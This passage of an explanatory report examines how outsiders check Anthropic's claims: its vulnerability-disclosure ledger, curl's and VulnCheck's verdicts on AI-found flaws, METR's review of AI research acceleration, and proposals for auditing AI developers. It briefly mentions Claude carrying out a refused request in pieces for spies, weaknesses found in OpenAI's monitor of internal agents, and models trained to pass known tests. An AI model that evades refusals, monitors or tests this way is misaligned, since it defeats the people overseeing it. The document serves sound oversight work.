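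One example from Help Net Security suggests a reason for the gap. Mythos Preview rated a flaw in Temporal Server, a program that coordinates long-running jobs, as critical because an attacker could interfere with other users' jobs. Temporal's maintainers rated it low, at 2.3 out of 10, because the attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. A model that reads only the source code may lack information about who normally holds such a credential.

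### The ledger of fingerprints

Anthropic can't publish a flaw before the maintainers have had time to fix it, so it publishes a hash commitment instead. The dashboard includes a ledger of 7,349 of these. Each is a fingerprint of one finding's details, calculated with SHA-3-512, a public formula that turns text of any length into 128 characters.

Suppose Anthropic finds a flaw in an imaginary program called Parcel. The fingerprints in this example are invented and shortened.

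| Text | Fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Parcel, line 40: no length check | 3f9c07… |
| Parcel, line 41: no length check | b2e815… |

In June Anthropic publishes only "3f9c07…". Nobody can run the formula backwards to recover the text, so attackers learn nothing useful. In September, after Parcel's maintainers have fixed the flaw, Anthropic publishes the text. Anyone can then run the text through the formula. If the result is "3f9c07…", Anthropic had exactly this text in June. If the company had changed line 40 to line 41 after seeing the maintainers' repair, the result would be "b2e815…" instead.

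An attacker could guess a text as short as this one by trying many variants, but the real documents are much longer. According to Anthropic, they include the project, the location of the flaw, a technical description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the program that demonstrates it.

Anthropic adds details to a ledger entry as the finding moves through the process. On November 2 the newest entry began "7a7d464d009b", and readers could see only a date and the status "pre-disclosure". Anthropic adds the severity ratings once it has sent the report, and names the project and the type of bug only when the time allowed for a fix has run out.

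A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the flaw is real, because a mistaken report produces a fingerprint too. It also doesn't show that the list is complete. Anthropic lists only findings it has reported or plans to report, so more than 30,000 candidates have no entry.

Withdrawn entries are hard to interpret. Anthropic promises never to remove a fingerprint, which stops it from quietly deleting its mistakes. But if it withdraws a finding before publishing the details, readers see only the fingerprint and a date. The finding may have been wrong or already known, or Anthropic may have edited the text, which produces a new fingerprint and a new entry.

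The dates are weaker evidence than the fingerprints. Anthropic takes each entry's "date committed" from its own records, and that date can be earlier than the day Anthropic calculated or published the fingerprint. In the Parcel example, Anthropic could first publish "3f9c07…" in September with a June date beside it, and the text would still match the fingerprint. Only a copy that somebody else saved in June could prove the date.

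In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, Coopersmith (2026) told a public security mailing list on May 23 that the ledger had up to 1,611 entries. The message records the list's approximate length that day but not its contents, because Coopersmith did not copy the fingerprints. Garrity found in September that Anthropic had updated the ledger only in bulk, so the date Anthropic gives for revealing a finding may not be the day the public could first read it. Dates matter when two teams claim the same discovery, and Garrity counted 18 published findings that maintainers had fixed before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic could remove the doubt about new entries by having an outside service sign and date each batch of fingerprints.

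Readers should soon be able to check more of the texts. Starting on January 1, 2027, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the time allowed for fixing newly reported flaws from 90 days to 30 for severe flaws and 45 for the rest. Some severe findings had already passed the old deadline without publication, and Anthropic gave the software's maintainers another 30 days. The new deadlines do not apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Most of the 3,225 direct reports probably fall under that exception, so the texts behind their fingerprints could stay unpublished indefinitely.

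### VulnCheck's count

The most persistent outside critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) appeared a week after the November update and called the results a "staggering failure". VulnCheck sells data about vulnerabilities, including which ones attackers use, so it benefits if customers believe that a large number of raw findings is worth little without such data. Garrity's September article ended with an advertisement for that data. Still, readers can check most of VulnCheck's figures against the dashboard, and the individual numbers are largely right.

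| | VulnCheck | Dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| CVEs from Anthropic's findings | 442 | 230 |
| Findings repaired | 217 | 629 |
| Repaired since early September | 15 | 208 |

VulnCheck counted more CVEs than Anthropic did because it also searched the public catalogue, security advisories and changes to the Linux kernel. Its count is therefore better evidence for Anthropic's work than Anthropic's own, even though VulnCheck presents it as disappointing. The CVEs VulnCheck counted are about 0.5% of the 93,450 published in the year so far. This figure understates the flaws found, because most findings are still secret and maintainers often fix a flaw without requesting a CVE. But CVEs are imperfect evidence too, since the review of fuzzing papers found that many of them were invalid or ignored.

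The two counts of repairs measure different things. VulnCheck counted the 217 ledger entries with the status "fixed". The dashboard's 629 includes every reported flaw for which Anthropic knows the maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Anthropic's glossary does not define "fixed", but a delay in publication could explain much of the gap, since the company generally waits 45 days after a patch before publishing full details. VulnCheck found only 15 repairs since September and concluded that they had almost stopped. By Anthropic's count, maintainers repaired another 208 flaws in those two months, up from the 421 patched findings that Garrity recorded on the dashboard in September.

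The repair rate also depends on the denominator. VulnCheck compared its 217 repairs with all 37,966 candidates, which gives 0.6%. But maintainers can only fix flaws they know about, and they had patched 12% of the 5,087 that Anthropic reported, which is still low. Some reports were recent, and some of the bugs may not deserve a fix, but Anthropic also wrote in May that several maintainers had asked it to slow down because they needed more time.

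VulnCheck seems to have misread the duplicates in the ledger, which rose from two in September to more than 1,600 in November. It took the rise as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held them back. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a bug that matches another of its own findings. VulnCheck also asked how the true positive rate could rise while duplicates increased. This is possible because a real bug that a model finds twice counts as real both times. The repeated reports still wasted maintainers' time.

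VulnCheck also reports that attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, and treats this as evidence against the danger that Anthropic described. But Anthropic's project aimed to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them, so the low number could mean either that the project worked or that the flaws were never very useful to attackers.

Some of the criticism was clearly right. In June, Garrity pointed out in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that the ledger omitted the FreeBSD flaw Anthropic had showcased in April. The dashboard now lists it. Outsiders can spot a missing flaw only if it is already public, as this one was.

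Poireault added another error in press coverage by writing that Garrity had found 5,276 ledger entries "validated as real unique vulnerabilities". That number is the total of 7,349 entries minus the duplicates and the withdrawn ones. Most of the remaining entries are reports that Anthropic sent without the firms' review.

### curl's verdicts

The maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, have published verdicts on two sets of findings. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, who was unimpressed by Mythos Preview, describes the first in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. In May, somebody with access to the model scanned curl's code and sent him a report of five vulnerabilities that the model itself had "confirmed". After several hours of work, curl's security team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated its severity low. Three of the others described behaviour that curl's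 documentation already mentions, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not classify as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among those.

The second set came from OSS Scanner, which sends reports without human review to projects that ask for them. Stenberg (2026) recounts in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that curl enrolled at the end of October and on November 5 received an automated email announcing 45 security vulnerabilities. The scanner had rated one medium and the other 44 low.

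| curl's verdict | May, 5 findings | November, 45 findings |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 0 | 1 |

The report that was completely wrong had the problem backwards. Its proposed change would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described real problems in the code, and 11% described vulnerabilities. Anthropic's critics could compare the 11% with its 94.2%, and its defenders could quote the 91%. Stenberg writes that the reports are of high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities".

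Much of the apparent conflict with 94.2% comes from how a true positive is defined. Anthropic counts a bug as a true positive even if the maintainer considers it outside the project's threat model, so a firm using that definition might have accepted many of curl's 36 ordinary bugs. Nobody knows how many, because the firms did not review these reports and might have rejected some as harmless. The samples also differ, since the firms concentrate on findings that look severe and the scanner had rated nearly all of curl's as low severity. The similarity between 91% and 94.2% could therefore be a coincidence. Anthropic could check by giving the 45 reports to one of its firms without curl's verdicts.

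curl had also raised its own bar. The project had decided to stop treating the least plausible problems as low-severity vulnerabilities, and to call more of them "just a bug". Some of the 36 would probably have counted as vulnerabilities a year earlier. If ten of them had, the share of vulnerabilities would have been 33% instead of 11%, with no change in the scanner or in curl's code. The stricter rule may also explain part of the difference from other people's reports to curl, about 43% of which were ordinary bugs earlier in the year, compared with 80% of the scanner's.

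Anyone who disagrees can look at the evidence, because curl now handles minor vulnerabilities in public and Stenberg posted all 45 reports as separate entries in its bug tracker. A programmer could judge them again by curl's old rule or by Anthropic's. Outsiders can't do that for the 6,376 findings behind the 94.2% figure, because most of them are still secret.

On November 9, before curl had finished its verdicts, VulnCheck reported that curl had decided 19 of 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and said this put Anthropic's true positive rate in question. Judging by curl's final verdicts, most of those 19 probably described real bugs. They also weren't counted in the 94.2% rate, because Anthropic sent them three days after the dashboard's update and without a firm's review.

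### Maintainers as unpaid checkers

Anthropic created OSS Scanner because the company was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings", according to *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). The service gets reports out faster by leaving the validation to maintainers, many of whom are volunteers. Maintainers have to request the service, and Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends it only for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of severe flaws.

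Maintainers are in some ways better judges than the firms. They know how people use their software, they don't depend on Anthropic for fees, and they can publish what they like. But they are not neutral. A maintainer who calls something a vulnerability may have to write an advisory, request a CVE and release a fix quickly, while an ordinary bug can wait. This gives maintainers a reason to choose the milder label in doubtful cases, especially when they have dozens of reports to get through.

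Checking the reports took curl's team a lot of work. Stenberg turned the email's attachment into individual entries over several days to avoid overwhelming the others. He thought the reports were far too long. A few of the suggested patches were almost exactly right, but most repairs needed a person to work through the text and write the fix. Two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed, and the team had not looked at another 23 that the scanner had classed as ordinary. No user had ever complained of problems like these, which Stenberg calls "theoretical".

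Other maintainers are happier with Anthropic's reports. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation said, in a comment quoted by Pogorelec, that the reports it received were as good as those from people and sometimes better, even without human review. Arapov especially valued reports that came with a working exploit, because an engineer can verify those at once. An engineer can't verify a report about a theoretical problem in curl as quickly.

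The Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says that Anthropic and six other technology companies and divisions, including OpenAI and Google, funded $12.5 million in grants in March 2026 to help open-source maintainers sort the reports they receive and fix the flaws. Stenberg has said that curl may reconsider taking part if the scanner's findings remain this trivial.

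## METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A maintainer can check a report of a software flaw by reading the code, but outsiders can't directly check how much Claude speeds up Anthropic's own research, because the evidence consists of internal test scores, training records and staff observations. In 2026 Anthropic let METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) examine some of this evidence. METR is a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests what advanced AI models can do, and it also lists OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as past partners in trial risk assessments.

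The claim METR examined comes from Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report, which describes in 186 pages the catastrophes Anthropic's models might cause and how likely the company thinks they are. The report was published on August 14 and covers the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One section covers the risk from automated research and development, which is that AI could do so much of the work of building AI that progress outpaces efforts to keep it safe.

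In that section Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code added to its products. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that the company believed AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic rated the resulting risk of catastrophe as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic was less sure of that rating than before because its models had become too good for its best task-based tests.

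### Why a factor of two mattered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules the company wrote for itself, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. Second, the acceleration must plausibly come from AI doing the research, not from faster growth in computing power or other inputs. The threshold is an early warning, so Anthropic could cross it while the risk of catastrophe was still low.

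In the public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two. In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in that version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

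METR is right about this. The public sentence wasn't false, because it matched Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out that Anthropic thought it might already have passed two. Someone watching the threshold would want to know that, and only a person who had read both versions could have noticed the omission.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at about two and a half full-time people, or roughly half a year of work by one person. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, headcount, AI use and *training compute*, the computing power used to train models. METR called its access "unprecedented" in a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).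 That access included forecasts of how a future model would perform. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

Anthropic also narrowed the scope of the review midway. METR had planned to check how the company divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that check before METR had reached a conclusion.

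METR published two reports on November 5. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates the acceleration, and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges the claims Anthropic made in August.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

The published estimate uses AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from Epoch AI that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR divided the rate at which Anthropic's scores rose after October 2025 by the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. The result was 1.9, so the past year brought nearly as much progress as two years at the old rate.

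| Calculation | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Same question, other choices of analysis | 1.1–2.9 |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR's estimate depends a good deal on the choice of analysis. At the bottom of its range, 1.1, Anthropic would hardly have accelerated at all. The evidence that Anthropic is improving its models faster than before is therefore stronger than the evidence that it is improving them twice as fast. METR calls its conclusion highly uncertain, and Brinsa attributes it to most, but not all, of the staff who worked on the assessment.

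METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate also draws on unreleased models, and including the recent ones raised it from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The scores of internal models make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz writes that someone who looked only at public models could make that argument. Outsiders tested Mythos Preview, but they cannot test a model that Anthropic keeps in-house.

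These scores also come from well-specified tasks with clear answers. METR says their link to wider real-world ability is uncertain, and Anthropic's models are again nearing the top of many of the benchmarks. The news coverage left out some of this. AP (2026) summarized the story as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, which readers could easily take to cover everything the systems do.

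METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and that other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

The 80% figure may explain part of the apparent conflict with Anthropic's public statement. If progress is now twice the old rate and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the old rate. AI would therefore be making progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then be improving its models twice as fast as before and still be right that AI had not doubled the speed of its work. That doesn't excuse leaving out its private doubts, but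 readers should check which rate each "factor of two" is compared with.

### METR's verdict on the August report

METR agreed with Anthropic that the models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe. It also thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because AI can speed up research considerably before it can do the research without people.

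Cotra goes further and writes that Anthropic appears to have crossed the threshold already. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Cotra's claim is also about November, when Anthropic had more capable models than in July. Anthropic had told prospective investors that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

METR (2026) had taken a similar position in May, when it reviewed the same section of Anthropic's February report. Anthropic had rated the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models as very low, partly because of a survey of its staff. METR thought the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected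 the conclusion based on the report alone, but accepted it because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from what METR published. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR reported that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions.

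Anthropic told METR that the redactions were meant to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had given a more general reason for letting evaluators see what the public cannot. Some information would help malicious users, and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive.

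The reason is plausible. According to Bot Mutiny, METR's list of what it could not describe includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, all of which competitors would like to see. If the danger is that AI development is going too fast, helping competitors speed up would make it worse. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it.

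Readers can still infer something from a conclusion without seeing its evidence. Because METR could publish its main conclusions, it could presumably also have reported finding no acceleration. Its verdict is therefore informative in a way that a favourable report chosen by the company would not be. The disclosure about redactions also helps, because without it readers might have thought that the benchmark analysis was METR's whole case.

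Mowshowitz infers that METR has a stronger case than the one it was allowed to publish. That may be true, since METR found the unpublished evidence more informative than most of what was published. But METR also writes that much of the unpublished evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Another evaluator who saw the same material might have made a different estimate.

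Cotra tries to work out from public information what METR's result would imply. Improvements in AI come from training compute and from better methods. If each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, the total was two. To double that while compute still contributes one, methods would have to contribute three, which means improving three times as fast as before. Cotra allows for methods improving two to three times as fast.

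Finding better methods takes researchers' time and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model the two matter equally, so if compute stays the same, the speed of improvement grows only with the square root of labour. Improving methods two to three times as fast would take four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that it would take roughly ten times as much. In informal reports, Anthropic staff say that AI makes them about 12 times as productive.

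The two numbers are close, but this only weakly supports METR's estimate. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower than ten, so many different staff answers would have looked like a match. The staff were also estimating their own productivity, and METR had warned in May that such estimates can be poorly calibrated.

METR writes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) had explained in September that this matters so much in AI because researchers have no settled method for measuring the risk of losing control of AI, and companies do not make standardised claims that an outsider could verify. A financial auditor can keep a client's records confidential because others know roughly what a competent audit involves. But METR is still working out its methods, so other researchers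 would need to see the evidence to tell it where those methods go wrong.

Anthropic could make up for some of what is missing by letting a second evaluator study the same evidence without first seeing METR's answer. It could also publish a hash commitment to the full report now, and the redacted passages once competitors no longer have much use for them. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress obtain the full report, by subpoena if necessary.

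### Other reviews under other terms

The terms of METR's work have varied a lot, even within a few months.

In June, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about the results (METR 2026). METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists September 22 as the date of its review of Claude Opus 5.5. For that review, METR had ten business days of access, and Anthropic could edit the summary.

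In October, METR reviewed a different section of the August Risk Report, the one on AI systems that act against their developers' intentions in high-stakes settings. METR's staff saw the internal version of the report and no other confidential evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic redacted nothing. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments, but none altered a conclusion.

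| METR's work in 2026 | Access | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June) | The model, including its unedited reasoning, and written answers from OpenAI | Approval of the post |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September) | Ten business days | Could edit the summary |
| Risk Report, misalignment (October) | The internal version of the report | Veto, or redaction of any part |
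| Acceleration at Anthropic (November) | Eleven weeks of interviews and internal data | Redaction of non-public information |

Anthropic had a veto over the October review but removed nothing from it, and it removed most of the best evidence from the November assessment, where its rights were narrower. In October, METR had seen only one document, so it had few secrets to reveal. A review may have no redactions because the evaluator saw little, so the amount of redaction isn't a reliable measure of how open a company has been.

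Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction, though. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the AI agents they use internally. METR stated in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that the companies had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions, apart from what the report pointed out.

The short review of Opus 5.5 can't replace the longer assessment. Two weeks may be enough to test a finished model, but METR spent eleven weeks on the acceleration question and was still unsure whether the answer was nearer 1.3 or 3. However, an evaluator with a small staff can do more of the lighter reviews, and can do them before a company's claims are out of date.

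On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team broader access, similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news article, reports that Anthropic has given the team's six members company hardware and a place to work, and that it has no veto over the publication of their risk analyses. By the time of the announcement, about four-fifths of the period for the November assessment had passed.

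### METR's independence

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the assessment and says it accepts none for work of this kind. That removes the incentive that distorted the pollution audits in Gujarat. METR also has plenty of money from elsewhere. In August, it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months.

METR does accept free tokens from AI companies. During the assessment it used Anthropic's mostly for data analysis, but it says it also uses such tokens for its own research and engineering. The tokens have some value to METR, though they seem unlikely to matter much given how much funding it has.

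Relying on companies for access is a more serious form of dependence. A company can decline to work with METR again, which would cut METR off from the information that makes its reports valuable. METR acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access. Anthropic says that evaluators should not depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate, but an evaluator that needs the company's permission to see anything depends on it in practice.

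METR and the companies also recruit from the same small community. During the assessment, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this, and a colleague who had no such conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also discloses social ties with people at AI companies. Some connections go back to METR's origins in the Alignment Research Center, another non-profit, which received grants from Open Philanthropy in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

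A critic can reasonably question METR's independence, because METR uses Anthropic's data, interviews Anthropic's staff, shares much of their outlook on AI and needs Anthropic to invite it back. The shared outlook could bias METR in either direction. Researchers who already expect AI to speed up its own development may be too ready to find that it has, and funding them from another source would not change that.

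METR's record is the best evidence against the suspicion that it mainly wanted to please Anthropic. It said publicly that Anthropic's February evidence was inadequate, found an error in how the company had counted its survey, and contradicted the impression left by "not yet by a factor of 2". Mowshowitz also writes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, which is evidence against the suspicion that METR found what it expected.

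I think that reply has limits, because in both reviews of the automated research sections METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low or very low. METR may well have been right both times. But readers have not yet seen what happens when METR tells Anthropic that a model is too dangerous to keep using, which is when the threat of losing access would matter most.

In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not meant to claim "to have audited anything" or to be providing meaningful oversight. The November assessment came much closer to an audit, because METR examined confidential evidence and compared Anthropic's position with a stated threshold. It still fell short in some respects, because Anthropic could drop part of the plan and nobody had agreed in advance how much evidence would count as crossing the threshold.

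### What employees can tell an evaluator

An evaluator also needs the company's employees to speak frankly, since part of METR's evidence from Anthropic came from interviews. Besides testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR joined the non-profit Redwood Research in a three-week exercise inside the company. Bot Mutiny reports that they found weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal AI agents. OpenAI says it has repaired the weaknesses that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

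If a company disciplined a researcher over what they had told an evaluator, an outsider would need to see the company's policy on sharing information, the messages and the terms of the evaluator's access to judge the case. The researcher might have shared information that the policy protects, even if their job included talking to the evaluator, or the company might have applied the policy more strictly to them than to others.

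Whoever was right, other employees might then be more careful about what they tell evaluators. That would be hard to detect, because an employee can leave out a doubt in an interview without saying anything false. Before an assessment begins, a company could write down what its staff may tell the evaluator and promise not to punish anyone who keeps to those terms.

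## Proposals and laws for auditing AI developers

METR had unusually good access to Anthropic, but Anthropic could still drop part of the assessment and remove evidence from the published report. Researchers, governments and Anthropic's chief executive have proposed rules that would give companies less discretion, but very little of what they propose is law yet.

The most detailed plan is *Frontier AI Auditing*, published by Brundage and colleagues in January 2026. It defines an audit as a rigorous outside check in which auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security and evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both jobs require "deep, secure access to non-public information". Auditors can still verify claims when standards are missing. For example, they can check whether a company ran a test as described even if nobody agrees on what counts as safe enough.

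The plan covers companies whose models are at most a year behind the best. It mostly leaves out open models, such as the Chinese one that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Several of its more than 40 authors work for organisations that assess AI, including METR, and those organisations would probably get more work if audits became routine.

### Why the plan covers whole companies

An audit can be accurate about the model it examined and still give a misleading picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an *abstraction error* and describe several ways it can happen.

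A developer runs many models at once, so auditors might approve its main product and never see an internal tool with much broader permissions. A company can also make an approved model more dangerous by connecting it to a new tool or relaxing a filter. A model that refuses a harmful request in one conversation may carry it out in pieces, as Claude did for spies described in Anthropic's 2025 report. Protecting the public product does little good if a thief can copy the model's *weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model, from a poorly guarded server.

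Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at a company's computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. If a company can't account for a large share of its computing power, for example, it may be training a model the auditors don't know about. Under the Common Criteria, by contrast, the vendor decides which part of its product the laboratory examines.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

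The plan grades audits by *AI Assurance Level* (AAL). At higher levels, auditors get more access, spend longer on the audit and accept fewer claims without checking them. The costs are the authors' own rough estimates.

| Level | Access | Duration | Confidence it would justify | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months | No glaring problems in that system, if the company's statements are true | $300,000–600,000 |
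| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the inner workings of key systems, samples of logs, records of computing use, interviews across the company | Months | The company did what it claimed in the areas sampled. Clever fraud could still go unnoticed | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, staff and decisions, with continuous monitoring | Several years | The conclusion is very likely true, and most concealment would come to light | Several million dollars a year |
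| AAL-4, very high | The same, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Continuous | The conclusion holds even if a well-resourced company is trying to cheat | Several million dollars a year |

In January, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of current practice. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at the time. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with large investments.

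METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic resembled AAL-2 in its length and its use of interviews and internal records. But it addressed only one question, and METR did not have unrestricted use of Anthropic's internal systems, so it was probably between AAL-1 and AAL-2.

The levels describe access and effort, and the confidence in the table is a prediction. Nobody has measured how often an AAL-2 audit would catch a company that reported only its best test results. The Infineon chips passed about 80 evaluations at demanding levels, so a high level is not evidence of a high detection rate. Brundage and colleagues suggest ways to measure how reliable audits are, such as having a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access. Until somebody has done that many times, a reader can't assign a probability to "moderate assurance".

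### What AI companies want from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are AI developers, gives the industry's view in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025). The report describes how members use or might use outside assessors, and it distinguishes three functions, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In a confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work, for example by rerunning its tests with the same prompts and scoring. The Forum calls such reruns "replication testing", although in this report's terms they are closer to reproduction. They can reveal that the developer ran a test incorrectly or that a small change in wording alters the result. Assessors usually focus on results that are surprising or close to a danger threshold. An exact repeat may be impossible, because models can answer the same prompt differently each time and the developer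 may be unable to share its equipment.

Assessors can also review a test's design without running it. A model that does well on questions about dangerous germs may only know ordinary microbiology, and a hacking exercise may mostly measure skill at puzzles. A design review can expose such problems, but it can't show that the developer ran a good test badly. In a third kind of confirmation, assessors examine whether the results support the developer's conclusion about safety.

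To check robustness, assessors test the claim with their own methods, which may include trying to get around the model's safeguards. This is closer to replication. AISI's simulated networks are an example because AISI chose the tasks and conditions.

Supplementation means lending the developer expertise or staff that it lacks. The Forum acknowledges that this is less about evaluating safety claims. A biologist who designs a test under the developer's direction would count as part of the first party by ISO/IEC's definition, even if employed by another organisation. Readers therefore need to know what outside experts did, not just that a company involved them.

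The Forum and Brundage and colleagues agree that outside assessment can't replace a company's own safety work, but they differ over who should control the assessment. In the Forum's report, developers decide when outside assessment is useful and how deep it should go. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own methods and to widen an audit if they find something worrying. They also say that auditors should judge a company less favourably if it refuses access without a good reason.

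### How deeper access can lead to leaks

An auditor with deep access to a model can leak it, or lose a password to someone who uses it to steal the model. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, rate these risks for different kinds of access. They wrote the paper for RUSI, a British defence think tank, and drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project.

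| What the evaluator can do | Risk of model theft | Other risks rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Send prompts and read the answers | Medium | Bypassing safeguards |
| Read the model's inner workings | High | Accidental exposure |
| Change the model's inner workings | Medium | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that continues after the evaluation |
| See the training data | Not rated | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure |

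Even letting people prompt a model carries some risk of theft, because a rival could train an imitation on a large number of its answers. But someone who copies the weights has the model itself. The ratings are expert judgements, not measured rates, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative.

A model can leak without a break-in. In 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Meta could not get it back from everyone who had downloaded it.

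Developers and evaluators can reduce the risk by limiting access to what a particular test requires, making passwords expire automatically, screening the evaluators, and agreeing by contract when to destroy data. Hurel and colleagues recommend protecting the weights with secure enclaves, which are protected computing environments where an evaluator can work with a model without taking a copy away. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors can work on the company's premises or divide the most sensitive information among several people. Anthropic and AISI have taken part in trials of enclaves that keep both the model and the test questions secret, but those trials involved only small models that were not in use.

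Some of these protections make an audit worse. Hurel and colleagues recommend that developers review evaluators' queries for suspicious patterns. Brundage and colleagues want to keep developers from observing the tests, because a developer that knows the questions can train its model to pass. Both concerns are reasonable, and a separate organisation could address them by keeping the logs and opening them only if it suspected theft. Limiting access to a predefined task also protects the developer, but it stops auditors from investigating unexpected findings.

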